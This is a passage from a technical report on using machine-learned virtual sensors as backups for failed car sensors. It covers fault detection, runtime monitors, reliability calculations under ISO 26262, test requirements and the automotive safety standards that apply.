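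| Faulty sensor | Velocity: radar, gyroscope, magnetometer | Acceleration: radar, gyroscope, accelerometer | Acceleration: radar, magnetometer, accelerometer |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | Pass | Pass | Pass |
| Radar | Fail | Fail | Fail |
| Gyroscope | Fail | Fail | Pass |
| Magnetometer | Fail | Pass | Fail |
| Accelerometer | Pass | Fail | Fail |

The software runs each check separately for forward and sideways motion, which gives six error values and shows which accelerometer axis is faulty.

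Verma and Bernstein tried this on a small rover that drove a zigzag course on a tennis court. After 20 seconds, they added random errors with a standard deviation of 1 m to the radar data. All six error values rose sharply above their thresholds, which correctly identified the radar as the faulty sensor. When they added a slow oscillation to the gyroscope instead, the pattern pointed to the gyroscope.

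Each error value is a root-mean-square average over the last ten seconds, and its threshold is twice the value with healthy sensors. A fault that makes the error ten times its normal size therefore pushes the average over the threshold after about 0.3 seconds. A fault that triples the error takes almost 4 seconds to do so, during which a car at 120 km/h travels 125 m.

The method assumes that only one sensor is faulty. If the magnetometer and gyroscope failed together, all the checks would fail and the table would wrongly identify the radar as the faulty sensor. The reference point also has to be stationary. If the radar were tracking a lorry, the lorry's braking would look like a fault, so a car could use this method with road signs more easily than with the vehicle it follows.

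*Data-Driven Sensor Fault Diagnosis with Proven Guarantees* (2025) describes a way to handle several faults at once with a set of recurrent networks, each designed to respond to a fault in one sensor and ignore faults in the others. The tests used a simulation of a vehicle's roll.

Dahiya and Gupta's replacement test is another way to identify the faulty sensor. If the air-flow reading is suspect, for example, the software estimates a healthy value from engine speed, torque and one other sensor. It then checks whether replacing the reading with this estimate improves its prediction of another sensor's value, such as nitrogen oxides. If it does, the air-flow reading was probably wrong. The test identified the correct sensor in 96.7% of the faulty groups that raised an alarm.

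Identifying the type of fault was harder. The training covered offsets, scaling errors, noise, intermittent zeros and capped readings. Dahiya and Gupta also tested the software on faults outside its training, including stuck readings, offsets that varied with engine load, and two faulty sensors at once. The software could decline to make a diagnosis, but it assigned one of the five trained types to between 90% and 98.5% of these groups.

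### Replacing the reading

*Car Sensors Health Monitoring by Verification* (Torkhesari, Yousefimehr and Ghatee, 2025) describes a system that detects faulty car sensors and replaces their values. It uses 20 signals from the engine computer of the Quick, a car made by the Iranian company Saipa. An autoencoder, a network that compresses its inputs and then tries to restore them, reduces the signals to 12 numbers and reconstructs all 20. The software compares each reading with its reconstruction. It grades a sensor as healthy if the difference is within 1σ and defective if it is beyond 4σ, with three grades in between, where σ is the standard deviation of the difference on healthy data.

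When a sensor is defective, a random forest (a model that averages many decision trees) estimates its value from the other signals. The developers measured accuracy with the coefficient of determination, *R*², which is 1 for a perfect estimate and 0 for always guessing the average. For vehicle speed, the autoencoder's *R*² was 0.99975, but the random forest's was 0.836.

The difference arises largely because the autoencoder receives the measured speed as an input and the random forest doesn't. The typical error is √(1 − *R*²) times the standard deviation of the signal. If speeds have a standard deviation of 20 km/h, the typical error is 0.3 km/h for the autoencoder and 8 km/h for the random forest, and only the second figure is relevant after the speed sensor fails.

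The autoencoder's high score may be a weakness. It uses 12 numbers to represent 20 signals, so it could pass some of them through almost unchanged. If it did this with speed, a reading 10 km/h too high would produce a reconstruction also nearly 10 km/h too high, and the residual would stay small. Torkhesari and colleagues give no rates of missed faults or false alarms that would show whether this happens. Their data also arrived only once every one to ten minutes, which may be enough to schedule a repair but not to control a moving car.

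A car could avoid the problem of detection by using the estimate all the time, but this would usually make things worse. Dahiya and Gupta measured the effect for the truck engine's fuel-flow sensor. They used estimated fuel flow to correct calculations of carbon dioxide emissions, on the assumption that one hour in a hundred contained a sensor fault:

| Treatment of the fuel readings | Average error per engine-hour |
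|---|---|
| Leave all of them unchanged | 0.053 kg |
| Replace all of them with estimates | 0.349 kg |
| Replace only those the software judged faulty | 0.009 kg |

Replacing every reading with an estimate was more than six times as bad as ignoring the faults, because the estimates were less accurate than a working sensor. The selective version replaced 7,803 of the 11,591 faulty fuel readings and none of the 82,804 healthy ones.

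### Checking the estimate without the sensor

*From Physics to Machine Learning and Back* (2025) describes virtual sensors in machine monitoring as both backups for failed sensors and references for finding faulty ones. A car that loses its only speed sensor can still use the virtual sensor as a backup, but not as a reference, because there is no longer a measurement to compare with the estimate.

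One remaining option is for the network to estimate its own uncertainty. Instead of a single speed, it gives a mean *μ* and a standard deviation *σ*. If the errors follow a bell curve, training minimizes

*L* = (*y* − *μ*)² / (2*σ*²) + ln *σ*

where *y* is the true speed. Suppose the estimate is off by 2 m/s. If the network gave *σ* as 0.5 m/s, the penalty *L* would be 7.3. It is 1.2 for a *σ* of 2 m/s and 2.3 for a *σ* of 10 m/s. The network therefore does best when its stated uncertainty matches its actual errors.

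The network learns from its training data how much uncertainty, *σ*, to report, so on an unfamiliar road it may be badly wrong and still give a small *σ*. Engineers therefore add a detector for out-of-distribution inputs, meaning those unlike the training data. According to *Out-of-Distribution Detection for Safety Assurance of AI and Autonomous Systems* (2025), such a detector should recognise both single unusual inputs and gradual shifts in the data. When it detects either, it can alert a person or trigger a fallback with reduced performance.

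A detector that flags unusual inputs can react to harmless ones and miss dangerous ones. A new kind of asphalt might trigger it without affecting the estimate much, while a speed reading frozen at 120 km/h looks entirely normal.

Lin, Dutta and colleagues (2025), in *Safety Monitoring for Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems in Out-of-Distribution Scenarios*, propose predicting safety violations directly instead. Suppose the gap to the next vehicle must stay above 10 m, and the software predicts that it will shrink to 14 m. If 95% of recent predictions were within 5 m of the true gap, the gap might be as small as 9 m, so the monitor raises an alarm. A technique called adaptive conformal prediction adjusts the 5 m margin as the errors grow or shrink, but this requires measuring the actual gap afterwards. A car that has lost its ranging sensor may not be able to do that, so the margin could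 become outdated just when the car depends on it.

### Combining the network with a physical model

A physical model can provide both a check on the network and an alternative to it. In 2022, Sieberg and Schramm used a simple measure of familiarity to decide how much weight to give each. They divided the range of each network input into segments, so that every combination of segments formed a cell, and counted the training examples in each cell. While the car drives, the software finds the cell for the current inputs and calculates a confidence level

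*τ* = *p*_c / *p*_max

where *p*_c is the number of training examples in that cell and *p*_max is the number in the fullest cell. A Kalman filter then combines the two estimates of the roll angle. It assigns a variance of *τQ* to the physical model's prediction and (1 − *τ*)*R* to the network's estimate, where *Q* and *R* are fixed. At *τ* = 0, the filter relies entirely on the physical model, and as *τ* rises, it gives the network more weight.

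This is how their software protected the car from the faulty steering signals in the closed-loop tests. They also simulated a lap of the Hockenheimring racetrack, where most of the driving was unlike the training data. The RMSE was 0.53 degrees for the network, 0.32 for the physical model and 0.27 for the two combined. The network improved the result despite being less accurate overall than the physical model, because the filter used it mainly where it had plenty of training data.

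The confidence level has three weaknesses. A cell with 200 examples gets a confidence of only 0.02 if the fullest cell has 10,000, even though 200 might be enough. The number of cells also grows exponentially with the number of signals. With ten segments per signal, three signals give 1,000 cells and eleven give 100 billion, nearly all of them empty. The confidence also stays high when a small steering offset moves the inputs from one well-filled cell to another.

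*Uncertainty-Aware Hybrid Machine Learning in Virtual Sensors for Vehicle Sideslip Angle Estimation* (Kalyanasundaram, Chandra Sekaran and colleagues, 2025) describes a network that estimates its own uncertainty instead. The network, a transformer, uses two seconds of data from nine signals to estimate the sideslip angle and the uncertainty of that estimate. It uses a distribution with heavier tails than the bell curve, which gives large errors a higher probability. Two physical models run alongside the transformer.

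The simpler physical model assumes that the tyres roll exactly where they point. If the front wheels are turned by an angle *θ*, the sideslip angle is then

*β* = arctan[(*l*_r / *l*) tan *θ*]

where *l* is the distance between the axles and *l*_r the distance from the rear axle to the centre of gravity. With the centre of gravity halfway between the axles and the wheels turned by 4 degrees, the sideslip angle is 2 degrees. This works well at low speed but not in fast bends, where the tyres slip sideways. The other physical model uses the differences between the wheel speeds, along with the yaw rate.

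The car has no sideslip sensor, so it can't directly measure the error in the sideslip angle predicted by the simpler model. But the same model predicts the yaw rate, which a gyroscope measures. The errors in the two predictions had a correlation of 0.73, so an error in the predicted yaw rate is a useful warning that the predicted sideslip angle is wrong too.

Kalyanasundaram and colleagues tried several ways to combine the estimates. One is a fixed rule that uses the network alone unless its uncertainty *δ* is above a threshold, which they set so that 10% of the validation data exceeded it. Above the threshold, the rule takes a weighted average:

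*β* = *δβ*_physical + (1 − *δ*)*β*_network

One version uses the simpler physical model up to 20 km/h and the other physical model at higher speeds. Another version uses a small second network, trained to combine all three estimates and their uncertainties. In the table, "fast bends" means speeds above 20 km/h with a sideways acceleration above 3 m/s².

| Estimator of sideslip angle | Mean absolute error | Largest error | Mean absolute error in fast bends |
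|---|---|---|---|
| Transformer alone | 0.16° | 8.23° | 0.20° |
| Simpler physical model | 0.41° | 5.32° | 1.95° |
| Wheel-speed model | 0.25° | 3.36° | 0.48° |
| Fixed rule | 0.15° | 2.38° | 0.34° |
| Learned combination | 0.12° | 1.79° | 0.15° |

The learned combination reduced the largest error by 78%. The transformer's uncertainty estimate was also very high when it made its worst errors, so it was a useful warning in this test. But in fast bends, the fixed rule was less accurate than the transformer alone, because it relied partly on a physical model that was even worse in those conditions. Doubt about the network therefore doesn't justify switching unless the alternative is better at that moment.

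The data came from five hours of driving in one Smart Fortwo on a test track, and the researchers did not inject sensor faults. A faulty wheel-speed signal would affect both the transformer and the wheel-speed model. A failure of the car's overall speed signal would also spoil the yaw-rate check on the simpler model, so the software might treat that model as unreliable even though its sideslip estimate needs only the steering angle.

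### Bosch's guarded estimator

In its July 2026 white paper, Bosch proposes an architecture that puts these parts together:

1. A learned model estimates the missing quantity from signals such as wheel speeds and camera data.
2. An independent monitor checks whether the inputs are outside the conditions for which engineers validated the model, and how uncertain the estimate is.
3. If the inputs are too unusual or the uncertainty is too high, limiting logic takes control away from the learned model.
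4. A deterministic fallback takes over, such as a physics-based estimator or a restricted driving mode, and the car moves towards a minimal risk condition.

Bosch doesn't explain the limits in detail. A plausible limit for a speed estimate would be based on tyre grip. A car can rarely accelerate or brake at more than about 10 m/s², so an estimate updated 20 times a second should not change by more than 0.5 m/s between updates.

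The company accepts that the safety case has to rest on the whole architecture, not just the AI model's performance. It claims savings of up to 30% in safety hardware and up to 40% in development and integration time. The paper gives no test data for either figure, and no detection rates or switching times. The hardware saving would depend on how much separate computing and wiring the monitor and fallback need to be independent.

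The learned model is useful even though the fallback must be safe by itself, because the fallback only has to support a short period of degraded operation. An accelerometer with a bias of 0.05 m/s² builds up a speed error of 0.85 m/s during a 17-second stop, which may be tolerable, but the error grows to 15 m/s over five minutes. A learned estimator whose errors don't accumulate could cover a five-minute drive to the next exit, with the accelerometer in reserve for an immediate stop at any point.

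This reply is sound as long as the fallback starts from a correct speed. If the software starts integrating when the sensor fails, the result has drifted too far by the time the car needs it. If it starts from the learned estimate when the monitor rejects it, the fallback starts with that estimate's error. The software could instead go back to an estimate from five seconds earlier and integrate from there, which would add only 0.25 m/s of error with the same bias. But that helps only if the monitor detects the problem within five seconds.

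### The Dependability Cage

*Connected Dependability Cage* (Aslam, Habib and colleagues, 2026) applies a similar design to object detection. Separate learned models analyse the camera images and the lidar data, and each produces a list of objects. A function monitor compares the listed objects within a safety zone around the car, including their type, distance and size. The software excludes a model that disagrees with the majority.

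An anomaly monitor checks whether the scene resembles the training data. If it doesn't, the car is supposed to switch to a detector that doesn't use machine learning. This detector groups nearby lidar points and fits a simple shape to each group, using rectangles for vehicles and cylinders for pedestrians.

The researchers tested the monitors on a Volkswagen ID.3 in a car park. In one scene, a box with a poster of a car stood on the road. The camera model classified it as a truck and the lidar model did not recognise a vehicle, so the function monitor triggered an emergency stop. In the other scene, a person lay on the road. The anomaly monitor flagged the unfamiliar posture, and the car stopped. After the researchers retrained the perception model on the recording, the monitor no longer flagged the scene.

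These two scenes show that the monitors can work, but not how often they miss a problem or raise a false alarm. With only two models, a majority vote could not have shown which was right. Aslam and colleagues have not yet tested the switch to the fallback detector. Both scenes ended in an emergency stop, which is a fail-safe response, whereas the design is meant to be fail-operational.

In *A Method for the Runtime Validation of AI-based Environment Perception*, Aslam, Buragohain and colleagues (2024) tested an earlier version of the function monitor on a stationary one-eighth-scale model car. This version can miss common-cause failures because it treats two empty object lists as agreement. If fog hid a vehicle from both the camera and the lidar, the monitor would raise no alarm. The two image detectors also couldn't determine distance, so the researchers added it from lidar data. If both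 lists use the same lidar, their agreement about an object's distance is not independent evidence that the distance is right.

The 2026 design would not help much if the lidar failed, because the fallback detector needs lidar data too. The design also depends on a correct speed reading, since the software uses the car's speed and braking distance to calculate the safety zone. A car that brakes at 6 m/s² needs 93 m to stop from 120 km/h but only 64 m from 100 km/h. If the speed signal read 100 km/h when the car was travelling at 120 km/h, a zone based on braking distance would end at 64 m instead of 93 m, and the monitor would ignore any disagreement about an object between those distances.

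## Can a virtual sensor provide the availability a fail-operational design needs?

A monitor can keep the car from acting on a bad speed estimate by rejecting it, but if the speed sensor has also failed, the car then has no speed value. A function needs safety-related availability when losing it would itself create a hazard. On plausible figures, a virtual sensor can reduce the rate at which the car loses its speed measurement just enough to meet the strictest rate in ISO 26262. That holds only if almost nothing disables both the sensor and the estimate at once, and if the estimate is usable in about 99.5% of emergencies. None of the tests described so far has measured how often the estimate is usable in emergencies.

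### What ISO 26262 asks of the hardware

ISO 26262 fits this problem awkwardly because the standard is mainly meant for functions that can safely switch off after a fault, according to *On the Application of ISO 26262 in Control Design for Automated Vehicles* (2018). But the safety goal in Schmid's thesis on fail-operational cars is that the car must not leave its planned path and collide, which requires the whole chain from sensors to steering and brakes to keep working.

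ISO 26262 gives target rates for how often random hardware failures may violate a safety goal. *Deployment Calculation and Analysis for a Fail-Operational Automotive Platform* (2014) uses the standard's definition of a random hardware failure as one that can occur unpredictably during a part's lifetime and follows a probability distribution. The 2018 edition of the standard expresses the rate as an average probability of failure per hour over the operational lifetime, according to *Calculating Probability Metric for Random Hardware Failures (PMHF)* (2018). The last column below assumes 6,000 hours of driving per car, the lifetime Schmid uses.

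| Level | Target per hour | Violations in a million cars over their lifetimes |
|---|---|---|
| ASIL D | 10⁻⁸ | 60 |
| ASIL B and C | 10⁻⁷ | 600 |

The metric does not count the errors of a learned model. Texas Instruments (2020), which makes chips for cars, notes that the calculation excludes systematic failures, which result from design flaws. If a network estimates speed incorrectly on wet cobbles, that counts as a systematic failure, even if it seems random. ISO (2018) also excludes nominal performance from Part 5, the hardware part of the standard. A car's hardware could therefore meet the 10⁻⁸ target even if its backup network were wrong on every wet road.

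The calculation below includes the network's errors because they can cause a crash as easily as a broken wire can. It illustrates reliability and could not be used to show conformity with ISO 26262.

### How often would the car lose its speed?

Suppose the speed sensor fails *λ* times per hour. The car can then lose its speed value in three ways:

1. The monitoring misses the fault, and the controller goes on using the bad reading. If *c* is the diagnostic coverage, this happens in a share 1 − *c* of failures.
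2. The monitoring detects the fault, but the same event has disabled the backup. If this is true of a share *β* of failures, it adds *cβ*.
3. The monitoring detects the fault and the backup still runs, but its estimate is unusable. If the chance of this is *q*, it adds *c*(1 − *β*)*q*.

The rate at which the car loses the function is therefore

*λ*[(1 − *c*) + *cβ* + *c*(1 − *β*)*q*]

Take *λ* = 10⁻⁶ per hour, *c* = 0.995 and *q* = 0.005. The table gives the result in units of 10⁻⁸ per hour.

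| Cause | No shared failures (*β* = 0) | 2% shared failures (*β* = 0.02) |
|---|---|---|
| Undetected fault | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| Shared failure | 0 | 1.99 |
| Unusable estimate | 0.50 | 0.49 |
| Total | 1.0 | 3.0 |

Without any backup, the rate would be 100, so the virtual sensor helps a great deal in both cases. But the rate with the virtual sensor triples if one failure in 50 has a shared cause. Better machine learning can't fix this, because even a perfect estimate would only lower the total from 3.0 to 2.5.

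Schmid gives a similar warning for complete driving systems. Two channels that each fail at 10⁻⁶ per hour would fail together at 10⁻¹² per hour if they were independent. With *β* at 1%, which he takes as the smallest value in the general industrial standard IEC 61508, the rate is 10⁻⁸, ten thousand times higher.

Carmakers have little basis for choosing *β*. The checklist in IEC 61508 is for industrial plants, and Schmid considers only a few of its points applicable to cars. The nuclear industry has collected data on shared failures for many years, but car architectures change too quickly for old data to remain reliable. To learn from cars on the road, manufacturers would also have to record faults to the millisecond, or they couldn't tell which fault caused which.

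The other values are uncertain too. Schmid uses a failure rate of 10⁻⁶ per hour and 99% diagnostic coverage as typical industry values for automated driving. At 99% coverage, undetected faults alone use up the ASIL D target, so the 99.5% assumed above is already demanding. His sensitivity analysis also found that the main channel's failure rate and diagnosis matter much more than the quality of the backup.

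On the failure rate *λ*, Richter, Puig Walz and colleagues (2023) found in *Components and their failure rates in autonomous driving* that most manufacturers keep their test data secret. They traced one published failure probability for radar to a source from 1954, and the lidar and camera values to a source that describes them as arbitrary. Their own attempt shows how hard it is to turn accuracy into a failure rate. They calculated 0.11 failures per hour for a pedestrian detector that was right 99.16% of the time over 8,000 images, which covered 267 seconds. But if 0.84% of the images were wrong, that is 67 errors in that time, or about 900 per hour. The two figures measure different things, and neither gives the chance that the car would lose track of a pedestrian for long enough to matter.

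The target also covers everything else that could violate the safety goal, including the steering, brakes and computers. If the speed measurement is allotted a tenth of the ASIL D target, the expression in square brackets has to stay below 0.001. Undetected faults, shared failures and unusable estimates could then together account for at most one in a thousand sensor failures. The ASIL B target is much easier to meet. With *c* = 0.995 and *β* = 0.02, the speed measurement would stay within the full 10⁻⁷ even if the estimate were unusable almost 8% of the time.

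The formula leaves out false alarms, which also make the car rely on the estimate. If they occur *f* times per hour, they add at most *fq* to the rate. In the earlier cruise-control example, the most cautious threshold gave one false alarm in 7,000 hours. With a *q* of 0.005, this adds up to 7 × 10⁻⁷ per hour, or 70 times the ASIL D target. The sensor still works after a false alarm, so the actual increase is smaller if the software can detect the false alarm and switch back. Software that locks out the sensor for the rest of the drive would need far fewer false alarms.

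### What counts as an unusable estimate?

An ordinary accuracy test, such as counting how often the estimate is off by more than 2 m/s, would give the wrong value for *q* because sensors don't fail at random moments. This is true even if the test never gave the estimator the failed sensor's reading.

Suppose the estimate is unusable on 4% of wet drives and 0.1% of dry ones, and a tenth of all driving is wet. The average is then 0.49%, just inside the assumption above. But if half of all sensor failures happen in the wet, perhaps because water gets into connectors, the average over all sensor failures is 2.05%. With no other shared causes, the rate of losing the speed value rises from 1.0 × 10⁻⁸ to 2.5 × 10⁻⁸ per hour. Engineers therefore have to measure *q* under the conditions in which the sensor fails.

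They also have to measure availability over the whole emergency operation. An estimate that goes wrong in the last second of a 17-second stop has still failed. If an estimate has a 0.03% chance of becoming unusable in any given second, the chance of failure is 0.5% over that stop and 8.6% over a five-minute drive to the next exit. The risk rises faster than this for methods whose error grows with time, such as integrating acceleration.

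Duration matters much less for backup hardware. Schmid assumed 36 seconds of driving on the backup channel and found that changing this time hardly affected the result. A part that fails at 10⁻⁶ per hour has a 10⁻⁸ chance of failing in those 36 seconds, half a million times smaller than a *q* of 0.005.

### How many tests would it take?

If the estimate fails in a share *q* of emergencies, the chance that *n* independent trials all succeed is (1 − *q*)ⁿ. For *q* = 0.5%, this drops to 5% at *n* = 598. About 600 trials without a failure therefore support a *q* below 0.5% at 95% confidence. In each trial, the engineers would have to disable the sensor and let the car drive using the estimate until it stops.

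Directly demonstrating a failure rate of 10⁻⁸ per hour would take about 300 million hours of driving without losing the function, or 34 years for a thousand cars driving day and night. Berk, Schubert and colleagues (2018) made a similar calculation with Bayesian statistics in *Absicherung der Umfeldwahrnehmung von hoch- und vollautomatisierten Fahrzeugen*, a paper on proving the reliability of car sensors. They arrived at about 2 billion hours for a rate of 10⁻⁹.

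Trials take far less time because engineers cause the sensor failures instead of waiting for them. At a rate of 10⁻⁶ per hour, 600 natural failures would take 600 million hours on average.

An estimator is likely to pass the trials only if its true *q* is well below the limit. The chance of 600 trials without a failure is only 9% if *q* is 0.4%, and 55% if it is 0.1%. After one failure, the engineers would need about 950 trials in total to support the same claim.

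The trials must also be independent and representative. Six hundred stops in one afternoon on a dry test track would largely repeat the same trial. If snow makes up 2% of driving, a representative set contains 12 trials in snow, and 12 successes can't rule out a failure rate of 22% in snow. A retrained network may need a new set of trials. Berk and colleagues list system changes among the problems that still lack a good mathematical treatment.

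Even then, the trials establish only *q*. Another 600 injected faults, all detected, could support a coverage of 99.5% if they resemble the faults that occur on the road. Fault injection can also show that an event disables both sources, but it can't establish how often that event happens, so estimating *β* would still require analysis and field data.

### Compared with other backups

The table applies the same arithmetic to other designs, with *λ* and *c* as above. It assumes that the car checks any duplicate hardware before each drive of up to four hours. The 2% for the simple fallback is only an example.

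| Backup for the speed sensor | Loss per hour, *β* = 0 | Loss per hour, *β* = 0.02 |
|---|---|---|
| Simple fallback, unusable 2% of the time | 2.5 × 10⁻⁸ | 4.4 × 10⁻⁸ |
| Virtual sensor, unusable 0.5% of the time | 1.0 × 10⁻⁸ | 3.0 × 10⁻⁸ |
| Duplicate sensor | 0.5 × 10⁻⁸ | 2.5 × 10⁻⁸ |
| Three sensors with a majority vote | about 10⁻¹¹ | 2.0 × 10⁻⁸ |

A duplicate sensor is slightly better than a virtual one if the shared failures (*β*) are the same. In practice, *β* would differ because two identical sensors share every design flaw, whereas a virtual sensor works differently but may need several inputs, each of which can fail.

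A duplicate sensor can also fail long before the car needs it. If nobody checked it for 6,000 hours, the chance that it had failed would reach 0.6%, which is no better than the virtual sensor's *q*. Checking it before each drive cuts that chance to a few in a million.

**Two-out-of-three voting** doesn't depend on diagnostic coverage, because two healthy sensors outvote the faulty one even if no monitor has detected the fault. Voting can't help when one event affects two sensors, so most of its advantage disappears at *β* = 0.02. The figures in the table ignore failures of the voter.

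Voting could also greatly reduce the testing needed. Berk and colleagues calculated the effect for object detection, where a sensor can miss a real object or report one that isn't there. They assumed a target of 10⁻⁹ dangerous errors per hour and ignored any error shorter than half a second. If three sensors err independently and the car accepts whatever two of them agree on, each sensor can make an error about once every 650 hours and the car will still meet the target. Engineers could check that rate with roughly 1,000 hours of driving.

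But the result is extremely sensitive to the independence assumption. Berk and colleagues use a statistical model in which *ρ* is approximately the chance that a second sensor makes the same error when the first one does. Their model gives these limits for each sensor:

| *ρ* | Permissible errors per hour for each sensor |
|---|---|
| 0 | 1.5 × 10⁻³ |
| 1% | 3 × 10⁻⁸ |
| 10% | 4 × 10⁻⁹ |
| 100% | 1 × 10⁻⁹ |

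At *ρ* = 1%, each sensor would need about 90 million failure-free hours. Berk and colleagues expect radar, lidar and cameras to be only weakly dependent because these sensors measure in different ways, and they are right that some benefit remains when dependence is weak. But the test becomes practical only if the dependence is almost zero, and they leave measuring it to future research.

**A simple fallback controller** takes over when the main system fails and provides a reduced function. *Development and Experimental Validation of High Performance Embedded Intelligence* compares three such arrangements for computing platforms rather than sensors. In the simplest, called Simplex, a less powerful safety controller checks the main one and replaces it if necessary. All results pass through the safety controller, so its failure can bring down the whole platform. The paper advises against this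 design for cars that drive without constant supervision.

The second arrangement uses two equal nodes that monitor each other. It keeps full performance after a fault but is the most complex. The third combines a self-checking main node with a simpler fallback. Both nodes send their results to the actuator, which uses the fallback's results only when the main node stops sending. The car may then be able to continue only for a short time.

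The comparison assumes that the units fail independently and that a faulty unit stops sending output. A learned estimator violates the second assumption because a network usually keeps producing plausible numbers in an unfamiliar situation. It therefore needs a monitor that can shut off its output.

With such a monitor, a simple fallback and a virtual sensor work better together than either does alone. Suppose the estimate is unusable in 5% of emergencies, the monitor notices 95% of these cases in time, and the fallback fails in 2% of the cases it receives. The combined *q* is

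0.05 × (0.05 + 0.95 × 0.02) = 0.35%

A mediocre estimator could therefore stay below the 0.5% limit, as long as it doesn't fail at the same time as the monitor and the fallback.

A virtual sensor could also settle disagreements between two physical sensors. *On-Demand Triple Modular Redundancy for Autonomous Vehicles* (Stoffel, 2025) describes a similar system for computers. Two computers run the same application and continuously compare results, and a third repeats the calculation only when they disagree. Stoffel tested the system on a bench and in a heavy truck, where it took up to 3.2 seconds to handle a fault. A car at 120 km/h travels 107 m in that time. A virtual sensor already running in the background could decide faster. Settling a disagreement is also easier than replacing a sensor, because the estimate only has to be closer to the right reading than to the wrong one.

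### The Bremen calculation for driverless trains

*Probabilistic Risk Assessment of an Obstacle Detection System* (Gleirscher, Haxthausen and Peleska, 2023), from the University of Bremen, gives a worked example of a hazard rate for a system with a learned component. The example is a freight train with no staff on board that uses cameras to look for obstacles on the track. The hazard is that the system reports a clear track when there is an obstacle, and the tolerable rate is taken as 10⁻⁷ per hour.

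The calculation has three steps:

1. Each detection module has two channels, one with a neural network and one with conventional image processing. The module reports an obstacle if either channel does. If each channel misses 4% of obstacles independently, both miss 0.04 × 0.04 = 0.16%.
2. The train meets an obstacle, or receives degraded images, twice a day. One module would therefore miss an obstacle 2/24 × 0.0016 = 1.3 × 10⁻⁴ times per hour, which is far too often. (The paper prints 6 × 10⁻⁵, which doesn't match its own factors.)
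3. Three modules work together, and the train brakes unless all three agree that the track is clear. The hazard rate is then 2/24 × 0.0016³ = 3.4 × 10⁻¹⁰ per hour, about 300 times better than required.

In this system, the result came almost entirely from classification errors, which a hardware metric ignores, and hardly at all from faults in cameras and voters. The railway standard EN 50129 has a similar gap, since engineers can count redundancy only against random hardware faults.

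The 4% is an assumption based on published error rates, and Gleirscher and colleagues propose a way to test it. They group obstacle images that the network treats alike into classes, then draw random images until every known class has appeared and an overlooked class of a given frequency would very probably have appeared too. The number of draws follows from the coupon collector's problem of how many packets one has to buy to get every picture card in a set.

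The calculation is valid only if the six channels miss obstacles independently of each other. Gleirscher and colleagues rely on separate cameras, processors, wiring and power supplies to keep hardware failures independent. Fog or snow could blind every camera, but the researchers expect at least one channel to detect this and stop the train.

They propose a statistical test for the software. Another algorithm marks the pixels that led each channel to its answer, and a chi-squared test checks whether the two sets are related. If they are, the engineers retrain or redesign the network. This check is useful, but it doesn't prove that the channels fail independently, as the calculation requires. Two channels could use different parts of an image and still both miss a dark object at night, because the object is hard to detect by any method. Independence between the three modules rests on different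 training and different image-processing software.

Even slight dependence between the modules' failures would make the hazard rate too high. If the other two modules also missed the obstacle in 1% of the cases in which the first one did, the hazard rate would be 1.3 × 10⁻⁶ per hour, 13 times the tolerable rate. To meet the tolerable rate, the other two must both miss the obstacle in no more than about one in 1,300 of those cases.

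The train depends on its network twice a day, whereas a car needs a backup speed estimate only when its speed sensor fails. At 10⁻⁶ failures per hour, that need is about 80,000 times rarer. A single estimator with a *q* of 0.5% might therefore be enough as a backup, though it would be far from adequate as the only source of speed.

The train's more important advantage is that it can brake whenever its modules disagree. That makes the design fail-safe, and each extra module makes it safer but causes more needless stops. A car that has to keep moving can't stop at every disagreement. In *A Stochastic Approach to Classification Error Estimates in Convolutional Neural Networks*, Peleska, Brüning and colleagues (2023) limit the argument even among trains, to freight and metro trains. They consider it infeasible for now to assure the safety of driverless high-speed passenger trains, because existing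 obstacle detection is reliable enough only up to 120 km/h.

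## What evidence do safety standards and vehicle regulators require?

A carmaker that wants to use a virtual speed sensor as a backup has to deal with both standards and regulations. ISO standards describe good engineering practice, and carmakers follow them voluntarily to show that they took proper care. Regulations are law, and in Europe, Japan and many other places, a new type of car needs official approval before it goes on sale. Neither standards nor regulations specify how good a learned estimate must be to replace a failed sensor. The carmaker has to work that out and then convince the approval authority that its estimate is good enough.

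### One failure, four standards

Suppose a car is driving itself at 120 km/h on wet concrete when the control unit that reads its wheel-speed sensors loses power. A learned estimator takes over, but all its training drives were on dry asphalt, and it gives 100 km/h. Cruise control that keeps a gap of 1.2 seconds plus 1 m now aims for 34 m instead of 41 m. Four ISO documents apply to different parts of this event:

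| Part of the event | Document | What the carmaker has to show |
|---|---|---|
| The control unit loses power | ISO 26262 | The car detects the fault and switches in time, and such faults are rare enough |
| The estimate is 20 km/h too low, though nothing in the estimator is broken | ISO 21448 | The risk from such errors is acceptable in the conditions the car will meet |
| The training data contain no wet concrete | ISO/PAS 8800 | The data, training and tests suit the network's task |
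| The car has to slow down and stop in traffic | ISO/TS 5083 | The driving system as a whole is safe, both at launch and afterwards |

ISO 26262 covers malfunctions. Its hardware part and *Road vehicles — Functional safety — Part 9* (2018) both exclude nominal performance, meaning how well a system works when nothing is broken. *Safety Integrity Framework for Automated Driving* (Werling, Faller et al., 2025) describes how BMW dealt with this limit in its first Level 3 system, which lets the driver look away but may ask them to take over. In the paper's example, if the specification doesn't require the car to slow down for potholes, failing to do so is not a malfunction, and the standard leads to no safety measure against it. The paper also points out that ISO 26262 expects developers to fix every error they find, which is impossible for a perception system because it will always make a few.

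ISO 21448, published in 2022, covers dangerous behaviour that occurs without a fault. Engineers look for conditions that cause it, such as the wet concrete in the example, and keep looking after the car goes on sale. For self-driving cars, the standard suggests starting from an acceptable risk for the whole vehicle and deriving what each component must achieve. Werling and colleagues find it vague on how to do this. A carmaker would have to work out for itself whether a speed error of 2 m/s is acceptable.

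ISO/PAS 8800, *Road vehicles — Safety and artificial intelligence* (2024), covers poor outputs, systematic errors and random hardware errors in AI components. An ISO draft has chapters on choosing metrics and thresholds, on protective architectures and on data. But according to Werling and colleagues, the document assumes that engineers already have a performance target for the AI component, and ISO 21448 is vague about how to set one. Its methods also don't vary by integrity level, so its advice is the same for a network at ASIL A as for one at ASIL D.

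The fourth document, ISO's *Road vehicles — Safety for automated driving systems* (2025), or ISO/TS 5083, gives guidance on design, testing and monitoring after launch. It applies to Level 3 systems and to Level 4 systems, which don't need a driver to take over.

Werling and colleagues warn that the overlap between standards can create extra work and leave gaps in responsibility. In the example, ISO 26262 treats the estimator as protection against a fault, while ISO 21448 treats it as a possible source of danger. One team might test that the car switches to the estimate correctly, and another might test the estimate's accuracy with every sensor working, but neither team could end up testing it on a wet road after the wheel-speed sensors have failed.

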